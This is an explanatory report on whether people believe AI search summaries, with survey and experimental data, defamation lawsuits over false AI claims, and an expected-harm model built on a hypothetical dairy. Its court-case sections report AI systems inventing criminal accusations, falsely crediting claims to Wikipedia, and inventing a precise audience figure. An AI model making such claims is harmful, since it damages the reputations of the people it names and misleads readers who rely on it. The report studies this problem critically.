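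Small changes in a question can also change the results a lot. In summer 2025, the Reuters Institute found that 24% of Americans who had recently seen AI search answers distrusted them. Pew found that 46% of those who had seen AI summaries had little or no trust in them. The Reuters Institute let people answer "neither trust nor distrust", while Pew's published answers had no middle option, so some of Pew's 46% may have had no strong opinion. Questions about news show the same effect. In 2025, 45% of British people said they trusted the news in their country. A few months earlier, only 35% had said they trusted most news most of the time.

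### Comparing AI with the news

Because of these differences, the fairest comparisons are within one survey. For its 2025 report, the Reuters Institute asked about trust in news, ChatGPT and AI search answers on similar scales. The first two columns of figures below cover all respondents. The third divides trust in ChatGPT by the share of people who had heard of it, to exclude those who hadn't. The last covers people who had seen an AI search answer in the past week.

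| Country | Trust the news | Trust ChatGPT | Trust ChatGPT, if they had heard of it | Trust AI search answers, if they had seen one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 72% | 32% | 41% | 49% |
| Japan | 60% | 31% | 44% | 60% |
| United Kingdom | 45% | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| United States | 36% | 27% | 37% | 49% |
| France | 36% | 27% | 35% | 48% |
| Argentina | 31% | 37% | 54% | 53% |

Among all respondents, people trusted the news more than ChatGPT everywhere except Argentina. Among those who had heard of ChatGPT, the gap disappeared in the United States and France but remained large in Denmark, Japan and the UK. AI search answers were trusted more than ChatGPT. In the United States, France and Argentina, people who had seen these answers were much more likely to trust them than the public was to trust the news.

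Even that comparison is not quite fair to the news, because people who had seen AI answers may differ from everyone else. Only 61% of Americans had seen one. If we count the rest as not trusting AI answers, the American figure falls from 49% to 30%, below the 36% for news. The result depends on how we count people who had not seen AI answers, and there is no single correct way to do that.

In the table, the answer varies by country, mostly because trust in the news does. Trust in AI search answers ranged from 40% to 60%, while trust in the news ranged from 31% to 72%. A newspaper story about Tarnwick would come from a source that most people trust in Denmark but not in Argentina. Trust in the news has since fallen in many places, including the United States, where it fell to 25% on the Digital News Report's stricter question.

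Answers about "the news" are also a poor measure of trust in the *Courier*. People may be thinking of channels they can't stand, and they might have more trust in a local paper or a report that names Paul Reyes. None of these surveys asked about truckers' forums.

The 2026 survey came closer to asking directly whether people think AI is more reliable. According to Simon, 64% of users said they use AI because it gets them an answer faster and more easily, and 56% liked being able to ask questions in ordinary language. Only 21% said they use it because it gives them more reliable information than other sources. People could evidently choose more than one reason. Others may think AI is more reliable without counting that as a reason to use it, so the true share could be higher. It still looks like a minority view, even among people who use AI.

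Some people who say they trust AI answers may mean little more than that the answers are good enough. When the Reuters Institute asked people in 2025 why they trusted AI search answers, many talked about speed. One said the answer was "usually close to what I'm looking for". The institute compares this to what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for something adequate instead of looking for the best. Others said they treated the AI answer as a first pass and checked it elsewhere, especially on subjects such as health and politics.

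Users also keep trusting AI even though they know it makes mistakes. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes come across information they think is inaccurate. According to Plainspoke, only 29% find it easy to tell what is true, 36% find it difficult and the rest aren't sure. People may catch an error about a football result or their own town, but almost nobody knows enough about Tarnwick's trucks to notice a false claim about them, so such claims would rarely count towards the 57%.

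According to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a set of reading notes on the nine-country survey, people with greater AI literacy seem to trust AI slightly less because they know more about its limitations. The researchers found this difference after controlling for how aware of AI people were.

All of these surveys depend on people understanding their own judgments. They may not always do so, since shoppers misjudged whether the AI summary or the reviews had changed their ratings more.

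### Whether readers open the sources

Surveys also ask how often people click through to the sources behind an AI answer. Press coverage of the 2026 Digital News Report gives two very different figures. Tobitt reports that 42% of people who use chatbots for news always or often click through. The figure is 4% in the key points of The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*, in a sentence about active users.

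The Reuters Institute chapter shows that the 4% is a share of all respondents in 27 countries and territories, including the great majority who don't use chatbots for news. (The Decoder gets this right further down its article.) Only 9% of those respondents used chatbots for news, and 42% of 9% is 3.8%, which rounds to 4%. In South Korea, 8% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through, and 14% used chatbots for news. That is about 57% of users, close to the 56% that Tobitt gives.

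The mistake makes the 4% look like evidence that hardly any chatbot users look at sources. It also makes chatbots look worse than search engines, for which the equivalent figure was 19%. Many more people use search engines for news, so we can't tell from these figures which group clicks more often.

Chatbot users who click through do seem more interested in checking. Their most common reason was to get more detail, but only 51% gave it, compared with 59% of search users and 60% of social media users. Another 44% wanted to verify the information and 43% wanted to find out about the source, and both reasons were more common than among search or social media users. A reader who clicks through to check might well find Tarnwick's denial.

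People probably overstate how often they click on sources. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 report, 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked on the links, 37% said sometimes and 28% said rarely or never. The institute considered this broadly in line with Pew's browsing records. That seems generous, because Lieb reports that Google users very rarely clicked on the sources cited in an AI summary. Some respondents may have wanted to sound careful, and others may have been thinking of the ordinary results below the summary.

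If so, links do less for Tarnwick than the laboratory results suggest, since they can raise trust slightly even when nobody opens them.

### What happened when researchers removed the summaries

Lieb also reports that people were less likely to click on any result when the page had an AI summary. By itself, this doesn't show that the summary kept them from clicking. Google chooses which searches get a summary, and it may choose ones that people would have finished without a click, such as how many ounces are in a pound.

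Agarwal and Sen (2026) dealt with this problem in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* by running an experiment on people's own searches. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans who mainly used Google and the Chrome browser, and had them install an extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people chosen at random. For another 374, it deleted every AI Overview before the page appeared and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, whenever they searched.

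Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of searches. The table shows what people did on those searches, depending on whether they could see the overview.

| Searches that triggered an AI Overview | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on the first ordinary result, when the overview was at the top | 0.12 | 0.23 |

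AI Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by about 38%, not counting clicks on advertisements, on which the overviews had no detectable effect. On searches that would not have produced an overview, the two groups clicked almost equally often (0.63 and 0.66 clicks), which is what we'd expect if the overview caused the difference. If the *Courier* report is the first result for a question about Tarnwick, it could lose about half its readers when an overview appears above it.

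Agarwal and Sen's figures also suggest that Pew's simpler comparison of searches with and without overviews was not badly misleading. Among people who used Google as usual, searches with an overview averaged 0.38 clicks and searches without one averaged 0.63. The 0.25 gap is close to the effect they measured by experiment. Searches that trigger overviews apparently would have led to almost as many clicks as other searches without them.

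The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Hiding an overview that appeared lower down made no difference. AI summaries in the shopping task also had more influence when they came first. But Agarwal and Sen did not randomize the position of overviews, and Google may put them lower on searches for which people were determined to visit a website anyway.

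The researchers call their paper preliminary and have yet to break the results down by type of search, so the results don't show whether people click more when they read an accusation than when they ask for a recipe. The participants were also paid volunteers on desktop computers, and someone searching on a phone may behave differently.

### What a missing click means

People clicked no outside link in 54% of searches even when the extension had hidden the overview. Of every 72 searches that ended without a click when people could see an overview, about 54 would probably have ended that way regardless. The overview accounts for the other 18, or a quarter of the total. Most searches without a click therefore can't be evidence that people trust the AI summary enough not to check it.

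Trust may explain part of the remaining quarter. Before the experiment, Agarwal and Sen asked participants to rate their trust in AI-generated information from one to five. People who answered four or five made about 0.10 fewer clicks per search than the rest when overviews were visible, but only about 0.02 fewer when overviews were hidden. We'd expect this if people who trust AI more also relied more on the overviews.

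The shrinkage was not statistically significant, however, and Agarwal and Sen conclude that the effect was broadly similar whatever people's level of trust. Their data are too imprecise to confirm this. Overviews reduced clicks by about 0.19 per search among less trusting people, and the extra reduction among trusting people could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 0.18. At the upper end of that range, overviews would affect trusting people almost twice as much. The clearer result is that overviews reduced clicks even among people who didn't report much trust in AI.

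Survey evidence on trust and clicking seems to conflict with the experiment. In the Reuters Institute's 2025 report, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they always or often clicked on the links, compared with 20% of people who distrusted them. The institute suggests that people may click to learn more rather than to check, or that those who click come to trust the answers because the sources support them. The findings can also be reconciled with the experiment if people who distrust an AI summary skip the whole box, including its links, and go to the results underneath. They would report rarely clicking on the summary's sources, but their browsing data would include many clicks on other pages.

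People may also not click because the summary has satisfied them. If they want to know when Tarnwick's farm shop closes, a correct summary leaves nothing to look up. But at the end of the two weeks, people who had lost the overviews and people who had kept them both rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. If overviews had satisfied people much better than ordinary results did, those who lost them should have been less happy with Google. More than 95% of each group hadn't noticed a change to their search pages or weren't sure whether there had been one. People who lost the overviews also didn't search more often.

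A general rating after two weeks may be too crude to detect a few seconds saved on each search. Still, people who considered AI their best source would presumably have noticed when it disappeared. Participants seem to have read whatever Google put at the top of the page, an AI summary for one group and a website for the other.

People may click less without being satisfied. The AI Mode group clicked on outside websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people using ordinary Google, but rated their experience at only about 3 out of 5. Many left the study early or installed other extensions to get around AI Mode. Those who stayed probably minded it least, so the average participant may have disliked it even more. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because so many people dropped out.

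At the end of the experiment, trust in AI-generated information was about the same in all three groups. This fits the idea that people who use AI trust it more mainly because those who already trust it choose to use it, rather than because exposure to AI summaries builds trust. But the experiment lasted only two weeks, and most participants had probably been seeing AI Overviews for many months before it.

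Haste may matter more than trust or satisfaction. If 64% of users turn to AI for speed and ease, reading a second page defeats their purpose. A hurried reader may neither accept nor reject the sentence about Tarnwick when she reads it, but she risks remembering it a month later as something she read about the company, without remembering where.

Someone might also leave without clicking because she thinks the summary is rubbish. Her browser would record the same thing if she believed every word. To tell the difference, researchers would have to ask people what they thought of the summary right after a search. An extension like Agarwal and Sen's could show a single question after searches about companies.

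For Tarnwick, the worst case may be a reader who doesn't care much. Suppose a shopper is choosing between two brands of milk and looks up Tarnwick on her phone. She thinks there is perhaps one chance in five that the summary is true, and in a survey she would say that she doesn't trust AI. But the two brands cost the same, so even a small doubt about Tarnwick is enough for her to buy the other one without opening the link.

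## Court cases about false AI claims

Unlike a shopper's decision to switch brands, a lawsuit sometimes leaves a record of what people believed, because those who read a false claim may come forward or have to answer lawyers' questions. A person falsely accused by an AI system can sue for defamation, which is, roughly, telling a third person something false and damaging about someone as if it were fact. To decide such a case, a judge may have to say how an ordinary reader interprets an AI system's answers.

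The table lists five cases. In the last three, most of the facts are still one side's allegations.

| Case | What the AI allegedly claimed | Evidence of who believed it | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters v. OpenAI* (Georgia) | A radio host faced a lawsuit for embezzlement | One reader, who realized it was false | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Two publishers against Google (Munich) | The publishers ran a scam | No reader named in the facts of the case | The publishers won a preliminary order in May 2026 |
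| *Starbuck v. Google* (Delaware) | An activist had committed sexual assault and other crimes | Two unnamed people who spoke to him | The judge let the case proceed in July 2026 |
| *Keene v. Google* (Illinois) | An author was serving a life sentence | Named people who saw similar answers | The judge let part of the case proceed in September 2026 |
| *Wolf River Electric v. Google* | An attorney general had sued a solar company | Lost business | The company sued in March 2025 |

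### A reader who was hard to fool

Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), an American gun rights group. ChatGPT told him that the foundation was suing Mark Walters, a radio host, and invented an accusation against Walters. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) quotes the answer, which described Walters as "accused of defrauding and embezzling funds from the SAF".

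Riehl was better placed than most readers to recognize the error. He sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its spokesmen. He had seen ChatGPT make things up before, and he knew the lawsuit was too recent to be in its training data. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

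Walters sued OpenAI in 2023 and lost in May 2025. Judge Tracie Cason gave three separate reasons, and only the first concerns how people read AI answers. She held that a reasonable user in Riehl's position, given his experience with ChatGPT and OpenAI's repeated warnings, would not have taken the answer as fact "without attempting to verify it". She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been careless by the standards of its industry, or that it had known the answer was probably false. Finally, Walters had conceded he suffered no actual damages.

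According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025), Walters also failed to show that Riehl had believed the accusation. The case is therefore evidence about only one reader, who wasn't taken in. It doesn't show that OpenAI's warnings protected him, because he also had inside knowledge, which might have been enough on its own. A stranger who asks ChatGPT about Tarnwick Dairy would have only the warnings.

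Goldman notes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, lawsuits like Walters's will fail. But he thinks Walters's case was so weak that it offers limited guidance. On the media law blog Inforrm, the lawyer Nataly Tedone argues that Walters would have struggled in England too. English law requires serious harm to a person's reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader didn't believe the claim.

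### Two publishers and another company's scam

In January 2026, a Google search in Germany for a publishing company's name and the word *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") produced an AI Overview about the company and one of its subsidiaries. The subsidiary mostly publishes books and magazines about technology and history. The overview called the two businesses "known for dubious business practices" (as translated in TCI Rechtsanwälte's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*), then described how the supposed scam worked and what readers could do about it.

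The overview cited a warning on a law firm's website. But according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the warning was about another company, which really is suspected of illegal practices. PPC Land, a news site about online marketing, reports that the judges looked at the pages Google had cited, none of which connected the publishers with the other companies named in the overview.

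In LG München I (2026), the Munich regional court barred Google from repeating most of the claims. The parent company had objected to ten and won on eight, and the subsidiary also won on most of its objections. Google argued that the overview had some basis in fact because customers had complained online about unjustified payment demands and subscriptions they had paid for but not received. Such complaints are common, and a summary that presented them as deliberate fraud would contain a far more serious claim than the customers made.

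Google also argued that users knew from the "AI" label and the links that they should check the information. PPC Land reports that the judges rejected this argument using an established concept in German media law, the *Titelseitenleser*, or front-page reader, who sees the headlines but doesn't buy the paper. The overview looked like a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable, so a casual reader had no reason to open the links. The judges held that Google was responsible for the statement even if a reader could have disproved it with some research. A newspaper likewise can't excuse a false headline by qualifying it later in the article.

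The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement rather than a list of other people's statements. Google's system had combined material from several pages under new headings and added connections that were not on any of those pages. The publishers had nobody else to sue, because the cited websites had never made those claims.

A Frankfurt court had taken a more lenient view of an AI Overview in September 2025, in a case plastic surgeons brought over its description of a medical procedure. According to PPC Land, the judges agreed that Google could be liable in principle but found that the text wasn't false when read in full. The two overviews were different, so the rulings don't necessarily conflict. Still, judges may find less harm in a summary if they assume people read all of it than if they assume people only glance at the top.

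The statement of facts in the Munich ruling includes no one who believed the overview or stopped buying the publishers' books. The publishers said the overview's claims affected their business, but they were asking the court to stop Google from repeating false statements, so they did not have to show how many people had believed them. The front-page reader is a legal assumption that German judges developed for newspapers, without any data on AI.

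According to the ruling, Google did not dispute that when someone typed in the company's name, autocomplete suggested the search that produced the overview. In late 2024, Li and Aral found that searches aimed at reaching a particular site rarely produced AI answers. That seemed to protect companies, because people with no particular suspicion would rarely see a false summary about them. Autocomplete weakens that protection, since a customer who only wants Tarnwick's opening hours could type "Tarnwick", see "Tarnwick scam" in the list and click on it out of curiosity.

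The publishers complained on February 2, but a search eight days later still produced a similar overview. Later versions included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. This would help new readers but not those who had already seen the accusation. Google told reporters it would appeal, according to Security Management, a magazine for security professionals.

### Two people who asked about it

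Robby Starbuck, an American filmmaker and conservative activist, is suing Google over 22 statements that he says its AI systems made about him between August and October 2025. They include claims that several women had accused him of sexual assault, that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and that he shot a man in the leg. Starbuck says all 22 statements are false and that the AI invented sources for them. Google hasn't argued that any of them are true.

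In its defence, Google accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to get these answers, Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters. The company also complained that he had not identified anyone "who was actually misled". If Google is right, the main reader of the false claims was Starbuck, who knew they were false.

Starbuck says that other people saw them too, including his children and colleagues. The most specific evidence concerns two people who approached him in 2025, whom he has not named. One, a woman, asked whether the assault allegations in an AI answer were true. The other "expressed belief" that he had joined the Capitol riot, based on an answer from a Google AI tool.

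Even if both conversations took place as he describes, only the second is clear evidence that someone believed the claim. The woman in the first took the claim seriously enough to check it with him, but she may have suspected that it was wrong.

Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 people. Google replied that he can't accuse its AI of constantly making things up and then ask the court to believe this particular answer. The number is nearly worthless as evidence of how many people saw the claims, because a chatbot normally has no record of what it has told other users and can invent a precise figure as easily as it can invent a criminal conviction. But Starbuck's use of the number shows how persuasive an AI answer can be when it supports what someone already thinks.

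In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams nevertheless accepted the figure for the time being and refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). At this stage, a Delaware judge has to assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decide only whether the plaintiff could possibly win. The description of the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), an interview with the law professor Eugene Volokh, calls these rules "unusually permissive". The decision therefore isn't a finding that anyone believed the statements, or even that anyone besides Starbuck read them.

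Google cited the Walters case to argue that a defamation claim must fail unless readers believed the statement. Adams replied that Delaware law does not require this. It is enough that a reader would understand the statement to be defamatory, and a reader can understand that an answer accuses a man of assault without believing it. Starbuck could therefore win without proving that anyone believed Google's AI.

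Adams did not decide whether Google's disclaimers were a defence. She had no evidence of how they were worded, how prominent they were or whether people asking about Starbuck had seen them. In the Walters case, the judge ruled only after both sides had gathered evidence, including evidence of what Riehl had seen.

At a hearing, Starbuck's lawyer said that Starbuck's two witnesses would eventually have to be named and testify, and added, "that's probably our problem at that stage".

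### A life sentence credited to Wikipedia

James Keene is an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, and the television series *Black Bird* dramatized his story. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google told users that he "is serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia". He says Google later added that the sentence was for murdering three women. Keene says the Wikipedia article contained no such thing.

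If this is true, Google's AI did something worse than omitting a speaker's name. Readers who see "Tarnwick altered its records" with no source may wonder where the claim came from, but adding "according to Wikipedia" gives them a reassuring answer. Anderl and colleagues' participants rated online encyclopedias as the most trustworthy kind of source in general. Google's warning that AI can make mistakes might not help, because readers may think that Wikipedia's editors, rather than the AI, are responsible for the claim.

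The false credit would also have made the claim easy to disprove, since anyone who opened the Wikipedia article would have seen that it didn't mention the life sentence. But the words "according to Wikipedia" may persuade readers that they don't need to look, because the AI appears to have checked already. The same problem would arise if a summary falsely credited an allegation to Ana Whitlock of the *Courier*.

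Keene says that he complained to Google several times in May and June 2025, and that the company privately apologized for an "unknown error". According to his amended complaint of October 2026, false statements continued to appear until late September. He says that in June 2026 an AI Overview again described him as serving a life sentence, and that in September another called him a former drug "kingpin", which he denies ever having been.

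The legal news service Mealey's reported in *Google* (2026) that Google told the judge ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as statements of fact because of their disclaimers. Google also described the overviews as starting points for research. In September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny reports that he saw the question of whether a disclaimer had appeared at all as a disputed question of fact, so the ruling doesn't settle how a disclaimer affects readers who see one.

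Keene's complaint names people who he says saw the same or similar results. That is a stronger start than Starbuck's two unnamed acquaintances, because lawyers can ask these people whether they noticed a disclaimer, looked at Wikipedia or thought Keene was in prison. But people who know Keene well enough to help with his lawsuit probably know that he is free.

### Lost customers

PPC Land also describes a lawsuit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, which alleges that Google's AI falsely said an attorney general had sued it and that such false claims cost it business. This is the closest of the five cases to Tarnwick's, since the alleged victim is an ordinary company and the readers who matter are its customers.

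Lost sales could be better evidence than anything in the other cases. A customer who gives up a solar installation because of an AI summary has acted on it, even if she says in a survey that she doesn't trust AI. A cancellation message that mentions the supposed lawsuit would be stronger evidence, especially if she wrote it before anyone thought of going to court over the summary.

A drop in sales alone would be much weaker evidence, because solar companies also lose customers for other reasons, such as high interest rates or a cheaper competitor. The company would need to show that it lost more business than it would have without the false claims. It could compare customers who had seen the AI's answer with similar customers who hadn't, though people who search for lawsuits against a company may already have doubts about it.

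Even a customer who cancelled because of the summary may not have believed it, since a small doubt can be enough to make someone choose another installer.

### Whether a risk of error is an excuse

When GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, the law professor Orin Kerr suggested that "no one who tries ChatGPT could think its output is factually accurate". If he was right, there would be little point in suing over a chatbot's false claims, because nobody would take them as fact.

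Eugene Volokh quoted the remark and replied to it in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Communications Can Be Defamatory Even If Readers Realize There's a Considerable Risk*. Most of his reply is about what the law requires and would hold even if most readers were sceptical. Under American law, a person who repeats a damaging rumour can be liable even if she says that it is only a rumour or that she doesn't believe it. Volokh argues that if a statement of disbelief is no excuse, a notice that the AI may be wrong can't be one either.

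This rule makes sense because people act on rumours. A parent who hears that a babysitter may have a criminal record doesn't need to be convinced it's true before hiring someone else, so warning her that the story might be false does little to protect the babysitter.

Volokh also disagreed with Kerr about what readers believe. He argued that OpenAI's advertising of GPT-4's results on bar exams and other tests would lead reasonable people to think it was fairly reliable. He also quoted OpenAI's own technical report on GPT-4, which warned that false answers can become more dangerous as a model becomes more accurate, because users who find it right about familiar subjects come to trust it on unfamiliar ones.

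A user in Eastport might ask a chatbot about her own job for months and rarely find a mistake. If she then reads in one of its answers that Tarnwick, a small dairy, alters its records, she has good reason to expect that to be right too. But plenty of reliable information exists about her job, so her experience is weak evidence of how accurate the chatbot is about a single allegation against a small dairy.

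Taken literally, Kerr's statement is now false. In the Reuters Institute's nine-country survey in 2026, 75% of people who had used AI to answer factual questions said they trusted the answers. But Kerr was describing much weaker systems, and he may have been exaggerating to make a point. The milder claim that most users know chatbots make mistakes is probably true, but many evidently still trust the answers.

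Volokh notes that, with some narrow exceptions, a person who repeats an accusation can be liable even if she includes the response to it. So a summary that names Paul Reyes and includes Tarnwick's denial would give readers a much better basis for judging the allegation than the flat sentence does, but it would not automatically protect the developer in court.

### Judges' readers and real ones

Judge Cason's reasonable user has learned from experience and warnings, and so tries to verify what ChatGPT tells him. Riehl fits this description, but most people in the studies don't. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study inspected links for only about one in ten of the answers that had them, and general disclaimers hardly changed trust in the German and Norwegian experiments. Nearly everyone has now seen a notice that AI can make mistakes. If courts treated everyone who had seen one as a reader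 like Riehl, almost no AI answer could be defamatory, however many people believed it.

The casual reader the Munich judges assumed is more realistic. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, most searches that showed an AI Overview ended without a visit to an outside website. This supports the judges' assumption that people rarely check what they read, but not that they believe it. Someone who searches for a company's name and "scam" may also be more careful than the average user, since she is already trying to find out whether she can trust the company.

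Google's argument that a link serves as a warning that the text comes from elsewhere and should be checked has the least support. In experiments, links made people trust an answer slightly more, though most people didn't open them. In the Munich case, the title of the law firm's post began *Vorsicht vor* ("Beware of"). A reader who glanced at it might have taken it as confirmation of the scam, unless she noticed that the next words named a different company.

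Google's statements in court are also in some tension with its statements to the press. In the Keene case, it argued that ordinary users don't take AI Overviews as fact. After the Munich ruling, a spokesperson said Google works to ensure that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information".

Both statements could be true, but the second makes belief more reasonable. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 of every 100 overviews are accurate. Someone who believes them all will be right 95 times, and a notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't help her find the other five, so she isn't foolish to believe one of them. But she would be wrong to assume that overviews are equally reliable on every subject. False accusations may well be more common in answers about obscure companies than the average suggests.

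On Inforrm, Tedone predicts that as AI becomes more popular and trusted, users will be more likely to accept its answers without checking, despite disclaimers. Judges would then find it harder to assume, as Cason did, that a reasonable user doubts those answers. Tedone offers no data, and the available evidence only modestly supports her prediction. Pew found that trust rose slightly over a year, but Agarwal and Sen found no sign in a two-week experiment that seeing AI Overviews increases trust.

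### Why lawsuits can't show how common belief is

A false claim usually reaches a court only if the person it describes finds out about it, and the readers who tell him aren't a random sample. Let b be the share of readers who believe the claim. Let s be the chance that a believer tells the person described, and t the chance that a disbeliever does. Then, among the readers he hears from,

$$\text{share who believed the claim} = \frac{b\,s}{b\,s + (1-b)\,t}$$

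Suppose 1,000 people read the summary about Tarnwick and half of them believe it. Most believers just buy other milk, and only one in 500 contacts the dairy. Disbelievers are more likely to send a screenshot, as Kevin Roose's friends and readers did, and one in 50 does. Tarnwick hears from one believer and ten disbelievers. Judging by those 11 people, it would conclude that 9% of readers believed the claim, when 50% did.

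Lawyers can push the figure the other way. Once a company decides to sue, its lawyers will look for customers who believed the claim, because they help prove that it did harm. Google's lawyers will look for people like Riehl. The witnesses at trial may therefore reveal more about the two sides' strategies than about readers in general.

The plaintiffs are also unusually well known. Walters has a national radio audience, Starbuck has a political following, and a television series told Keene's story. People look all three up and talk to them about what they find. A small dairy might lose customers for months without learning why, and it might not be able to afford a lawsuit if it did. A lack of cases from businesses like Tarnwick would therefore be poor evidence that false summaries don't hurt them.

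The results of the cases are also a poor guide to whether people believe AI claims, because they can depend on other things. In the United States, a public figure who sues over a false statement must prove that the people responsible knew it was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Starbuck could lose on that point even if thousands of people believed the output of Google's AI. The publishers in Munich won without naming anyone who had believed the overview.

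The amounts plaintiffs ask for don't measure belief either. Keene asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of the amended complaint, but for what appears to be $250 million later in it.

None of the judges had to compare AI with a human source, either. The Munich judges came closest when they applied a rule about newspaper headlines to an AI Overview. That rule implies that a casual reader may accept either one without checking, but not that she trusts the AI more. To determine whether she does, a court would need evidence of how the same readers would have reacted to the same accusation from a reporter like Whitlock, and no party to these cases has had a reason to collect it.

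The American cases may still produce facts that researchers can't get on their own. If the cases continue, the plaintiffs can ask Google for internal documents, which might show how often its AI repeated a claim, which disclaimer appeared beside it and whether anyone opened the sources. Those records would replace Starbuck's figure of 2.8 million with a real count of readers, but somebody would still have to ask those readers whether they believed the claim.

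## How much care developers should demand

A developer has to decide how its models should handle an allegation like the one against Tarnwick before anyone has surveyed the people who will read it. The decision doesn't depend on whether those people trust AI more than a newspaper, because belief is only one of four things that determine the likely harm from a false claim, and a source that people believe less can still do more damage.

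### Expected harm

The expected harm from a claim about a person or organization is roughly

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times p \times b \times L$$

N is the number of people who read the claim, p is the chance that it is false, b is the chance that a reader believes it, and L is what the person or organization loses for each reader who believes it. The numbers below are invented.

| | *Courier* report | AI summary |
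|---|---|---|
| People who read the allegation | 3,000 | 15,000 |
| Chance that it is false | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a reader believes it | 60% | 30% |
| Tarnwick's loss per believing reader | $40 | $40 |
| Expected harm | $7,200 | $18,000 |

The newspaper's readers are twice as likely to believe the allegation, but five times as many people read the AI summary, so its expected harm is two and a half times as great. With these numbers, the summary does more expected harm than the newspaper once more than 6,000 people have read it. A survey showing that people trust AI less than reporters would therefore not justify less care from developers. Care would be pointless only if hardly anyone acted on AI summaries, which the experiments with shoppers and search pages make very unlikely.

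The 15,000 is the most doubtful number in the table. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026. Google produced an overview for 39.8% of questions beginning with "did" but only 3.4% of two-word searches, and someone might type just "Tarnwick Dairy". If only 2,000 people saw the AI's sentence about Tarnwick, the expected harm would be $2,400, a third of the newspaper's.

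An editor decides whether to print one story, but a developer's training choices affect a model's answers about every business, surgeon and job applicant. According to Google, more than two billion people see AI Overviews. If a model tends to leave out who made a claim, it could do little harm to each subject but a great deal in total.

The formula also leaves out what people would have read otherwise. Suppose 5,000 of the summary's 15,000 readers would have opened the *Courier* report without the summary, and 60% of them would have believed the allegation. Tarnwick would then have lost an expected $12,000 anyway, so the summary adds only $6,000 to the harm. If enough people would otherwise have read a more convincing version, a summary could even reduce the expected harm to the dairy. This is a fair point in the developer's favour, but it doesn't apply when the AI system invented the accusation,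 because then no other version exists.

Multiplying averages can also mislead when the four numbers are related. People who ask a chatbot about Tarnwick may be about to order from it, so each of them could cost the dairy more than a typical newspaper reader would. They are also likely to use AI often, and frequent users trust AI more than average.

### How often AI summaries are wrong

Xu and colleagues' searches produced 7,583 overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into single factual claims and compared each one with the web pages the overview cited. This produced verdicts on 98,020 claims.

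| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages support it only in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |
| A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No cited page supports it | 7.0% |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Because an overview contained about 13 claims on average, 58% of the overviews they could check had at least one unsupported claim. Many of these mistakes would hurt nobody. One overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, while according to the cited source the spacecraft would only loop around it.

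The true rate of unsupported claims is probably lower than 11%. The researchers did not collect the text of pages on Facebook, Reddit, YouTube and similar sites, which overviews often cite. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some other failures came from weather forecasts that had changed by the time the researchers saved the page. The checking seems reliable, since human reviewers agreed with 98 of 100 sampled model verdicts, and the other two were too lenient.

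For Tarnwick, however, the figure could be too low. It measures whether a source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true, so a false report that an overview copied accurately would pass. The rules for splitting up the overviews also called for claims about the world rather than about a source, so the check wasn't designed to detect an overview that stated Reyes's accusation as fact.

The searches were all trending and just over half were about sports, so they also differed from a search for a small dairy. Support was highest on subjects with plenty of authoritative text, such as health (94.8%) and politics (93.7%). An overview about Tarnwick might have only one newspaper report and a truckers' forum to draw on, so it could well be less reliable than average.

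Earlier audits of other systems found more errors. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation of language models with web access, in which the cited sources failed to fully support 50% to 90% of statements. They also cite an audit in which ChatGPT Search confidently credited the wrong source in most of the cases tested. These audits used different standards and older systems, so they can't show how much more accurate AI Overviews are. The ChatGPT result suggests that the false credit to Wikipedia that James Keene alleges was not an isolated error.

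None of these figures covers only claims about people. A developer could measure the error rate for such claims by recruiting several hundred volunteers who are not famous, having its model answer ordinary questions about them, and asking them to mark the mistakes. Testing only celebrities would probably make the model look more accurate than it is, because so many accurate pages describe them.

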